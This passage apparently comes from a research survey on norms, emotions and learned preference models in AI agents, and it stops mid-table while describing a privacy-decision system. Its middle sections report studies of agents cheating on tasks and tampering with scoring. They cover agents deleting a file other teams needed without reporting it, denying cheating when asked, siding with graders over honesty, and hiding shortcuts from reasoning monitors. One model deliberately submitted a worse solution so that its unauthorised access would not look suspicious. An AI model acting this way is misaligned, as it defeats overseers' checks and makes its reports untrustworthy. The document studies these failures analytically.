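Agents that run on language models can describe emotions and norms in words, so designers no longer have to reduce them to numbers. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), an agent's emotional response to others affects its beliefs, desires and intentions through its moral judgement of those others. *Sentipolis* (2026) gives each of 25 agents an emotion module that is updated by conversations and later reflection.

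*Building Socio-Affective Artificial Intelligence for Interactive Multi-Agent Simulations* (Berga, 2026) describes a design in which a language model proposes actions and the program picks the one with the highest score. For each rule, the score adds a reward for compliance and subtracts the expected sanction, which is the sanction's severity times the chance of being caught. The agents also have emotions, but the score has no term for them.

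It is still unclear how much an emotion module contributes. Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, tried to reproduce two experiments with people by adding one prompt at a time to agents based on GPT-4o. In the first, an onlooker can pay \$2 to take \$6 from a player who shared nothing. Without individual personalities, every agent punished. Agents trusted punishers no more than anyone else until a prompt told them to consider what kind of person their partner was. They then sent punishers 22 percent more money. Agents still punished when they could do so in secret, but much less often.

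In the second experiment, which involved gossip and exclusion from the group, Cross and colleagues also tested a prompt about how the agent feels. But the agents reproduced the extra cooperation that people showed under the threat of exclusion only when given a prompt about the best strategy for long-term earnings.

*Outraged AI* (2025) examines emotion more directly, with 4,068 language-model agents and 1,017 people in a similar punishment game. It concludes that the models give emotion priority over cost when they enforce fairness. Its second study tested for causation by having only some of the agents report their emotions during the game. But the request to report emotions also changes the text the model responds to, so a difference in punishment might not come from anything like anger.

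*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects more broadly that experimenters often tell the agents what to want, for example to finish with as many units as possible, and that a model told it is in a "public goods game" has probably read about that game in training. Punishment can also undermine the norm it is meant to enforce. The review describes a simulation by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents had instructions to be very bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, nearly everyone cheated, and agents punished those who punished cheating.

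Language models also give a distorted picture of who feels what after someone breaks a norm. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), people attributed shame to the offender about 19 percent of the time and guilt about 22 percent, and closed models came fairly close to these rates. People also expected onlookers to feel shame or guilt, at a combined rate of about 19 percent for those close to the offender and 9 percent for strangers, but the models largely left this out. In an office simulated with such models, colleagues would condemn the assistant for revealing the employee's illness, but hardly any would feel guilty for failing to stop it.

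## What learned preference models know about norms and how they act on them

The language models in these simulations learned about shame and blame from data, mostly ordinary text, without being given a definition of either. Developers usually add a later stage of training in which people's choices between pairs of replies shape how the model behaves. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, for example, lists human preference data among the materials for that stage.

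### From pairs of replies to a score

Suppose the manager asks why the deadline slipped, and a rater compares two possible replies from the assistant. In reply $A$, the assistant says that the employee has been ill. In reply $B$, it says that it can't give the reasons but that the work will be ready on Thursday. The rater prefers $B$. Developers collect many thousands of such choices and train a preference model on them. This neural network, often a modified copy of a language model, takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number, the score $r$.

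The training relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}}$$

If $B$ scores 2.0 and $A$ scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a rater will choose $B$. Training adjusts the network so that its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

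Only the gap between two replies' scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The scores have no zero point that separates acceptable replies from forbidden ones, and when both replies violate a norm, the higher-scoring one may just be the less serious violation. In the logic of Turrini and colleagues, by contrast, whether a situation violates the employee's standards does not depend on the alternatives.

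Developers then use the scores to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. In the standard version, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of reply $y$ before this training, $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means a heavier penalty. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are the only possible replies, the assistant was equally likely to give either before training, and $\beta$ is 0.5. After training, $B$ is $e^{3}$, or about 20, times as likely as $A$. The assistant therefore gives $B$ 95 percent of the time, whereas about four raters in five prefer it.

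The finished assistant normally runs without the preference model, so most tests measure a language model that has been trained on both text and raters' preferences. These tests can't show how much of its knowledge of norms came from each source.

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained an earlier system, Delphi, to give moral verdicts directly, using about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. A user typed in an action, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's rude". Users soon found that small changes in wording could reverse its verdicts. General-purpose language models have since replaced it.

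### Predicting what people find appropriate

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well such models predict everyday norms in the United States. They paired 37 behaviours, such as crying, whistling and reading, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview, to make 555 combinations. Coincidentally, there were also 555 human participants, who each rated 50 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked each model five times to estimate the average human rating for every combination, and averaged its answers.

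GPT-4.5 differed from the average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any of the 555 people did. The other three models, all from 2025, were closer to the average than at least 98 percent of the people.

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated the average opinion while the people gave their own. If everyone knew the average perfectly but held opinions a point or two away from it, a model that guessed the average exactly would beat them all without knowing more than they did. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge this difference but defend the comparison, arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be.

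That defence fails in cases like the survey of landlords, who were more tolerant of unmarried tenants than they believed each other to be. A model that predicted the average *opinion* perfectly would miss the expectations that a norm depends on in Bicchieri's account. A test that asked both people and models what others would say would be fairer and more relevant.

A low average error can also hide large individual errors. These are some of the worst cases:

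| Behaviour | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

People who rated reading in church probably thought of hymn books and prayers, while three of the models seem to have rated it as if it meant ignoring the service to read a novel. Mumbling usually seems rude, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

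The models also tended to be wrong in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. A model used to check another will therefore often approve the other's mistakes.

Strimling and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to predict norms from text alone. But at least one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also trained on human preferences, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of training on text.

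### Scenes and stories

The writer of a scenario like "reading in church" has already selected the details that matter, but in real life an agent has to notice them. *EgoNormia* (2025) tests this by showing models first-person videos of people interacting and asking which action would be appropriate next and why. The best models of early 2025 answered roughly half of the questions correctly, compared with about nine in ten for people. Models have improved a lot since, so this gap is out of date. The format still usefully complements written tests, because a model can fail either by not knowing the norm or by not seeing that it applies.

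Results are more mixed for emotions in stories, where the models in *Beyond Right and Wrong* largely overlooked onlookers' guilt and shame. A good test of blame would have to change one condition at a time, as Stuart and Kneer did when they varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. A model could match people's average blame ratings and still fail such a test, for example if it responded only to how bad the outcome was.

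### Whose norms, and in what words

A preference model fits a single set of scores to all its raters, even when they disagree. Suppose 800 raters come from a group in which 70 percent prefer reply $B$ to reply $A$, and 200 come from a group in which only 10 percent do. Overall, $560 + 20 = 580$ of the 1,000 raters prefer $B$. If all of them judge the same pair, the best-fitting score gap is $\ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$ in favour of $B$. An assistant trained on these scores will lean towards $B$ with everyone, including the smaller group, most of whom prefer $A$.

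The same gap would result if all 1,000 raters belonged to one group and found the choice difficult, so an engineer who sees 0.32 can't tell that case from a disagreement between two communities. The logic of Turrini and colleagues would distinguish the groups because it records whose standards each outcome violates.

Developers can give the model information about the rater, or name a population in the prompt, as Strimling and colleagues did. But their results cover only the United States, and they warn that the models may do worse on the norms of culturally distant societies.

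The wording of a norm also affects whether a model follows it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied whether an agent's mandate presented a rule as an order, as information, or as a matter for its own discretion, and how large the fine was for breaking it. The agents complied in these percentages of runs:

| Model | Order, no fine | Information, no fine | Information, small fine | Discretion, no fine | Discretion, large fine |
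|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 96 | 96 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100 | 96 | 68 | 52 | 91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 40 | 3 | 71 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 81 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

An agent with discretion may reasonably think that it is free not to comply, so the zeros are less worrying than the effect of a small fine. When the mandate presented the rule as information, adding a small fine reduced compliance in four of the five models, perhaps because it made a breach look like something one can pay for. Each figure comes from only about 25 runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but Kimi's fall from 93 to 40 percent is too large to be chance.

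In every model tested, appeals to the expectations of the community, the industry or the media also produced more compliance than a government regulation did. The agents therefore responded to social pressure as well as to rules and penalties, but this doesn't show that they represent anyone's expectations in the way Bicchieri's account requires.

### Knowing a rule and breaking it

A model that predicts people's disapproval almost perfectly may still do what they disapprove of. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing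 a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

The differences between models are very large:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The low rates show that training can produce agents that seldom cheat, at least in these scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but it means outsiders can't check what counted as cheating in each run.

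Some agents may cheat because they don't realise that a shortcut is off limits. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Some models instead searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. The rate fell to 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and included a warning that cheating meant automatic failure.

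Telling the models the rule removed about three quarters of the cheating. Ignorance of the rule can't explain the rest. Four models cheated more after a warning, and overall the cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Banning particular methods may partly redirect an agent to others.

In another experiment, four models faced a sorting task that was sometimes impossible to complete honestly. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* reports that they often cheated to pass the tests, even when the prompt forbade it, and often acknowledged that this was dishonest. Models seem to admit cheating less often afterwards. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

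If an agent's words are evidence of its beliefs, an agent that calls its own shortcut dishonest and takes it anyway roughly meets the conditions for guilt given by Guiraud and colleagues, because it believes it is responsible for something that ideally would not be so. Those conditions do not limit what the agent does next, so a designer who adopted the formula would still have to connect guilt to conduct, as with learned models.

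### What other agents get away with

Agents also pick up norms from each other. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), some agents received a message from a peer who approved of cheating, while others had a peer who stayed silent. Among the agents that then cheated, 13.7 percent of those with an approving peer justified it as normal or common practice, compared with 3.4 percent of those with a silent peer. One wrote that "the team norm is to hardcode for broken suites", meaning that when the tests are faulty, the team writes the expected answers directly into the code.

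This comparison covers only agents that cheated, so it measures how they justified cheating, not how often they cheated. The effect varied widely and was strongest in DeepSeek agents, 35.6 percent of which said cheating was normal after receiving the message, compared with 2.1 percent without it.

In Bicchieri's terms, the message gave the agents an empirical expectation, that others cheat, and some of them mistakenly treated it as a normative expectation too, that others think cheating is all right. The users who would receive the work had given them no reason to think so.

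*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a single accepted cheat spread through teams of coding agents that seldom cheated when working alone. Agents that had seen such a cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. A warning from an honest agent reduced the cheating, but most agents still cheated after the warning once the team's record contained an accepted cheat.

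The accepted cheat may have influenced the agents mainly by showing them what would pass, which is a simpler explanation than conformity. One sentence about how the system accepted work was enough to make single agents cheat, even with no record of anyone else's behaviour. If so, the agents were responding more to whoever or whatever checks the work than to their peers.

### Siding with the grader

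A grader is any process that scores a model's output, and a preference model is one kind. An agent that cares about a norm and an agent that cares only about the grader's verdict behave identically as long as the grader rewards following the norm. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

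1. They wrote documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second set of documents reversed the roles.
2. They trained one copy of the same model on each set.
3. They put both copies in a situation where the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

If the model cares only about what its developers want, it should break the promise less often when it believes that the leadership prefers honesty. If it follows the grader, the pattern should be the opposite. They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from the same course of reinforcement learning:

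| Version | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise when it believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version sided with the grader far more often. A similar trend appeared across 14 coding tests in which the documents concerned trivial matters of style, such as whether to use double quotes. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than a grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over training. The change therefore seems specific to graders rather than a general increase in obedience.

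These versions came from a run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used. Højmark and colleagues think that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general, which would have lowered both rates. This would not explain the large gap between the two copies of the late version. The experiment doesn't show that training on human preferences would have the same effect as training on automatically graded tasks.

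The logics have a notation for the difference. With $m$ for the manager and $g$ for the grader, an assistant that wants to keep the employee's secret satisfies the first formula below, while one that wants a good verdict needs to satisfy only the second:

$$\mathrm{Goal}_a\,\neg\mathrm{Bel}_m\,\mathit{ill} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Goal}_a\,\mathrm{Bel}_g\,\neg\mathrm{Bel}_m\,\mathit{ill}$$

The second assistant has reason to keep the secret only when a grader is watching and can't be fooled. Its goal resembles the last clause of Adam and Longin's definition of shame, in which the agent wants its audience to think well of it. Writing down the two formulas doesn't show which one is true of a trained model, so finding out took an experiment.

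### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. One might also penalise a model for reasoning about a shortcut. To estimate the effect, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the written reasoning was subject to such pressure. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

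| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model did not take fewer shortcuts. If the signs of shortcuts in its solutions fairly reflect how many it took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have seen far less talk of cheating and might have thought the problem was going away.

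In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports Google's view that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It is uncertain whether larger models would respond the same way.

The result resembles a coping strategy that the logics describe, in which an agent averse to shame hides the facts from its audience. But these figures do not show that the model had anything like shame or planned to conceal what it did. Training made silent shortcuts more common because the model lost less reward for them.

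Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's description of its Claude Mythos model that comes closer to deliberate concealment. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution because, in its own words, a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Its stated reason was therefore to hide the breach, though a single case can't show how common such behaviour is.

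### What a score leaves out

The formula for keeping confidences does not specify how the assistant recognises a confidence. The employee may signal this by saying "Tom doesn't need to hear about this", starting to whisper, or mentioning a hospital appointment and then changing the subject. A learned model can use all of these cues without anyone having listed them. It also returns a ranking when candour and confidentiality conflict, whereas the same conflict produces a contradiction under the $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator.

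But a gap of 1.5 doesn't show why reply $B$ beats reply $A$. The cause could be the employee's request for secrecy, a general caution about health, or the helpful remark about Thursday. To find out, an engineer has to change one detail at a time and see how the scores change, whereas with a formula, the engineer could go through the clauses and find the one that decided the verdict.

Suppose the employee had instead said she was happy for the manager to know. Reply $A$ should now score higher, since the manager asked a fair question. If the gap only falls from 1.5 to 1.3, her wishes have little influence on the score, and the assistant will withhold the information from her manager for no good reason. A test that included only real confidences would have missed this, because the assistant gives the right reply in all of them.

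Such tests support a statistical claim about the assistant, which is weaker than a proof. If the assistant keeps the secret in all of 300 randomly chosen conversations, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that it leaks in fewer than 1 percent of such conversations, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one leak ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). The claim also depends on the assistant behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Højmark and colleagues describe models that recognised an experiment as a test and chose the answer they inferred the testers wanted.

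Supporters of learned models can reply that the verdicts can be made less opaque. Developers can write down principles, such as "don't reveal what people tell you in confidence", and have an AI judge name the principle that decides each comparison. People can then dispute the stated reason and more easily find out whose norms the system is meant to follow.

The stated reason may not be the real one, however. In tests of whether a model follows its grader, the two versions of o3 reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. At least 7 percent of transcripts must therefore contain such an action without explicit reasoning about graders. Similarly, a judge that cites the principle of confidentiality could be reacting to the word "ill".

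### Emotion concepts inside a model

Researchers can also look for the causes of a verdict inside the network. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "proud" and "angry", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed the stories and averaged it for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to get a pattern of activity for each one, called an emotion vector.

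The vectors respond to situations as well as to emotion words. In one prompt, a user had forgotten a birthday, and the user's mother found out that they had been at a party instead of calling her. In another, a coworker took the credit for a project and got promoted. Neither prompt mentions guilt or anger, but the matching vectors responded. The vectors also responded differently when the researchers changed only a number in a prompt, such as how many milligrams of a painkiller the user had taken. This suggests that the vectors reflect the meaning of a prompt and not just its words.

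The vectors do not capture all the distinctions in the logics. The words that the "guilty" vector makes most likely include "guilt", "conscience" and "blamed", but also "shame". Turrini and colleagues distinguish guilt from shame by whether the agent thinks it could have avoided the violation. The model may represent that difference elsewhere, but this list of words does not show it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They showed it every pair from a set of 64 activities, asked which it preferred, and converted the choices into Elo scores. Elo uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, where a 400-point lead normally means 10-to-1 odds of being preferred. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

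Next, they added a vector to the network's activations while it processed some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would then be chosen 77 percent of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". The vectors therefore help cause the model's choices, which a correlation alone could not have shown. The researchers report that the vectors also influence how often the model cheats, flatters users or resorts to blackmail.

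This is better evidence about causes than a stated reason, and it doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything. But it supplies only part of what a formula does. In the logics, a formula for anger specifies who is angry, at whom, and about which action. An emotion vector reflects whichever emotion matters at that point in the text and does not by itself indicate whose emotion it is, although the model can work this out from earlier parts of the conversation. Suppose the "guilty" vector responds strongly while the assistant drafts its answer to the manager. An engineer would have reason to inspect the draft, but could not tell from the vector alone whether the guilt was the assistant's, for breaking a confidence, or the employee's, for missing her deadline.

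## Systems that combine written norms with learned models

A learned model can recognise that a whispered remark was made in confidence, and a formal rule can then determine what follows. Several research groups have built systems that divide the work this way. Most of these systems use formal norms and leave emotions out, though in two proposals an agent learns what is worth doing from other people's distress or its own admiration.

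### A supervisor for a learning agent

In 2021 Emery Neufeld and colleagues introduced the *normative supervisor*, a separate program that checks a reinforcement-learning agent's options before it acts. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, describes the steps:

1. A labelling function turns the current situation into a list of facts.
2. The supervisor adds the norms as rules. Some rules require or forbid things, and others define terms, for example that turning right counts as proceeding.
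3. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the best of the rest by its own learned values. If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor recommends the ones that violate them least.

The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, where a rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it. This logic can contain both of the assistant's norms:

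$$r_1: \mathit{asked} \Rightarrow \mathrm{O}\,\mathit{tell} \qquad r_2: \mathit{confided} \Rightarrow \mathrm{O}\,\neg\mathit{tell} \qquad r_2 > r_1$$

If the manager asks for the reason, the assistant ought to give it. If the employee shared the reason in confidence, the assistant ought not to give it, and this rule outranks the first. When both apply, the prover derives only that the assistant ought not to give the reason. The same two norms produced a contradiction under the $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator. Someone still has to choose the ranking, because without it the two rules block each other and the assistant has neither duty.

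Neufeld's 2022 version uses the supervisor during training instead. The agent receives a punishment whenever the prover finds its action forbidden. Neufeld tested this in a version of Pac-Man where the player scores points by eating ghosts but has a duty to be benevolent, which further norms define. A weighted sum of points and punishments produced the same policy as a strict ranking that puts compliance first. The advantage of the ranking is that the punishment doesn't have to outweigh what the agent gains from a violation, as it does in a weighted sum.

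When the supervisor filters actions, the agent cannot take one that the prover has ruled out unless no other action is left. If the supervisor only punishes violations, the agent learns a tendency to comply, but nobody has proved what it will do in a new situation.

Punishment also gives the agent a reason to look for exceptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this *norm avoidance*. Alcaraz's agents learn under advisers that represent different stakeholders and argue about whether a norm applies in the current context, so an agent could create a context in which it doesn't. For instance, the assistant might ask the employee "All right if I keep Tom posted?" and treat a distracted "sure" as permission to tell Tom, her manager, about her illness. This resembles the agent that stops feeling guilty by eliminating a Significant Other. Alcaraz proposes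 ways to reduce norm avoidance but leaves formal guarantees to future work.

### Rules about the whole conversation

Neufeld considers temporal logic, which describes the order of events, better suited to simple safety constraints than to norms with exceptions. Confidences do depend on the order of events, however. One can write the assistant's norm with the operator $\mathsf{S}$, for "since":

$$\mathit{disclose} \rightarrow \neg(\neg\mathit{release}\ \mathsf{S}\ \mathit{confide})$$

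If the employee confided the illness, the assistant may not disclose it until the employee releases the assistant from the confidence. This rule still applies weeks later, whereas anger in the logic of Adam and colleagues ends with the next action.

Engineers now build such monitors for agents based on language models. *VIGIL* (2026) describes one that checks an agent's entire run so far and turns each decision into a single query to an automatic solver. It can do this because a recorded run is finite, so a temporal rule about the run expands into an ordinary formula. The system in *Soteria* (2026) also verifies a plan in advance, so the agent can return to that plan if the monitor blocks an action. Without this, the assistant could only refuse, which would be of little use to the manager.

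### From sentences to formulas

Few organisations have their norms in logical notation, so several teams have language models translate them. The accuracy varies widely:

| Material | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications code | Generated rules that fully match an expert's | 36 of 45 |
| Telecommunications code | Expert's rules that the model found | 36 of 52 |
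| University policies | Rules correctly labelled as obligation, permission or prohibition | 86.9% |
| University policies | Rules turned into a valid formula | 351 of 443 |
| Arguments in medical ethics and related reasoning | Explanations that a theorem prover accepts | 80 of 103 |

*From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the first two rows, which describe a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on similar examples. The model is old, so current ones would probably do better. The score is also somewhat harsh, because it penalises the model for a correct rule that the expert left out.

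A perfect score may not be possible, because experts disagree too. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act. Working independently, they agreed on about 3 percent of rules, even when the rules were compared by meaning rather than exact wording. After settling on a shared vocabulary, they agreed on 26 to 53 percent.

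Horner and colleagues show the model several examples, including a confidentiality clause. The clause forbids a company to disclose personal information about a complaint unless disclosure is required to manage the complaint with the industry ombudsman or the customer expressly consents. The second of the three resulting rules obliges the company to disclose the information if the ombudsman asks for it, whereas the clause only lifts the ban. A checker would apply this stricter rule correctly, and its output would not reveal that the rule differs from the clause.

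The university policies come from *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026), which also tested its system on lease contracts. There the system's F1 score fell from 0.81 to 0.37, and for permissions it was 0.04. F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Leases say that a tenant "shall be entitled" to something, while the system had learned to associate "may" with permissions and "shall" with obligations. Offices have their own idioms too, such as "I'd rather this didn't go further", which contains no word that such a system would recognise as a prohibition.

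In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) had GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model translate arguments into four logics for a theorem prover to check. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, the logic behind the $\mathrm{Idl}$ operator. Translations into the richer logics, which handle duties that arise after a breach, had more syntax errors.

Their 80 successes can include explanations that the language model rewrote after a proof failed, which it may do up to three times. In one case, a feverish, confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life, and the conclusion is that one ought to treat him. After the first proof failed, the model added the premise that when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason not to treat no longer counts, "you ought to give the treatment". The prover can confirm that the conclusion follows,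 but the added premise settles the moral question, and a person still has to decide whether to accept it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) states that a translation is correct only if the text and the formula permit the same actions in every situation that can arise. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous, so people and programs review the output instead. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and colleagues (2026) pair a language model that writes rules with one that criticises them, and report that the resulting rules cover much more of the original policy than earlier handwritten ones. With *Soteria*, people add the cases that the model missed.

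Translation also needs a written text, and most social norms are not written down. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) partly addresses this for traffic rules by having the model write out the unstated context before it produces logic. A similar step could turn "she lowered her voice" into "she wants this kept private", but the second statement would be the model's guess.

### Inferring what someone cares about

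Emotions offer evidence about norms that nobody has written down. Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, propose running the definitions of emotions backwards, from the emotion to the value behind it. They define joy as follows:

$$\mathrm{joy}_i(a,v) := \mathrm{B}_i(v \wedge \langle -a\rangle\neg v) \wedge \mathrm{Val}_i(v)$$

Agent $i$ is joyful about action $a$ if $v$ is one of its values and it believes that $v$ is true and was false before $a$. An observer often sees the emotion and the action but not the value. For example, a robot sees its user drop a cup of coffee and become distressed. The user may care about the cup or the coffee.

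The robot builds an argument for each value. Only one value can explain the distress, so the two arguments attack each other and the robot draws no conclusion. Later the user drops an empty cup and is not distressed. The robot then builds a *blocking* argument that the user does not care about the cup. This defeats the argument for the cup and leaves the coffee as the explanation.

The assistant could reason in the same way. Suppose it copies the manager into a message about the employee's clinic appointment, and she is upset. She may want to keep her health private or to avoid seeming unreliable. If she doesn't mind the manager hearing that she overslept, privacy is the better explanation.

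The method relies heavily on people showing what they feel. As Luo and colleagues describe the scheme, blocking arguments attack other arguments and nothing attacks them, so one calm reaction outweighs any number of distressed ones. If the employee once hides her annoyance because the manager is in the room, the assistant concludes that she does not mind. Luo and colleagues report no experiment, so it is unknown how often this would happen. Weighing the reactions as evidence for and against each value would be more robust.

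An assistant that learns from people's distress may also have to cause distress first, for example by revealing something before learning that it was secret. It could avoid this by watching how people react to what others do. But *NormGym* (2026), a test of how language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms, found that agents learned only from their own violations, not from other agents' violations or compliance. Training them to predict what they and others were allowed to do helped somewhat.

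### Choosing whom to imitate

Admiration could let an agent learn from good conduct instead. Govindarajulu, Bringjsord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, formalise a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, on which people learn what virtue is by studying those they admire. The learner proceeds in four steps:

1. It admires someone else's action if it believes that the action's total value for everyone is positive and that none of its consequences is bad. A further condition allows some agents to be more easily moved than others.
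2. Once it has admired the same person $n$ times, it treats that person as an exemplar.
3. It looks for traits, meaning kinds of action that the exemplar performs in most of the situations that allow them.
4. It generalises from those situations to a rule.

For example, if the exemplar is honest with Jack and with Jill, the learner concludes that one should be honest with everyone.

Unlike Adam and colleagues' definition of admiration, this one includes no norm and no element of surprise. It also rules out admiration for actions with bad consequences, which is a problem in the office. Suppose a personnel officer keeps the employee's secret, and as a result the manager cannot plan the week. If the model lists that as a separate bad consequence, the learner cannot admire the officer, however much good the silence did. The learner would therefore learn only from people who never faced a dilemma.

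The fourth step generalises from two cases to everyone, which is not a valid inference. If the officer kept quiet about Jack's illness and Jill's, the learner may conclude that one should keep quiet about anyone's illness, even when speaking to an ambulance crew. The proof system can then show that the assistant follows its rule, but not that the officer followed the same rule. Govindarajulu and colleagues call their formalisation embryonic and report no test of it.

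No comparable system seems to exist for language models, but *Reading the Room* (2026) shows why one might be useful. In the paper, a newcomer joins a group of agents whose hidden norm controls access to the others' reasoning. Newcomers needed an explicit framework for reasoning about norms before they could learn the hidden one. They also copied behaviours that served no purpose, and kept doing so even when copying was penalised. An exemplar threshold would limit which agents a newcomer copies, but it would not show which of those agents' habits matter.

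### The employee's confidence, step by step

ARIEL, a system that decides whether an assistant may share a user's data, comes closest to the office case. Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, base it on *contextual integrity*, a theory that judges each flow of information by the norms of its context. The theory describes a flow by the type of information, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient and the conditions of sharing (*Privacy Conductor*, 2026).

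ARIEL remembers which flows the user has approved or refused. A language model sorts the possible values into levels, for example from the least to the most sensitive data and from the most to the least trusted recipient. Two fixed rules then apply:

- A refusal carries over to a request at the same level or higher.
- An approval carries over to a request at the same level or lower.

ARIEL compares only requests that differ in at most one respect. If no earlier decision applies, or if those that apply are evenly split for and against, it prompts the user.

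Suppose the employee says, "Tom doesn't need to hear about the clinic", and Tom, her manager, later asks why the deadline slipped:

| Step | What happens | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Record her wish | "Clinic visit, to the manager, to explain a delay: refused" | Learned judgement |
| Describe the new request | "Illness, to the manager, to explain a delay" | Learned judgement |
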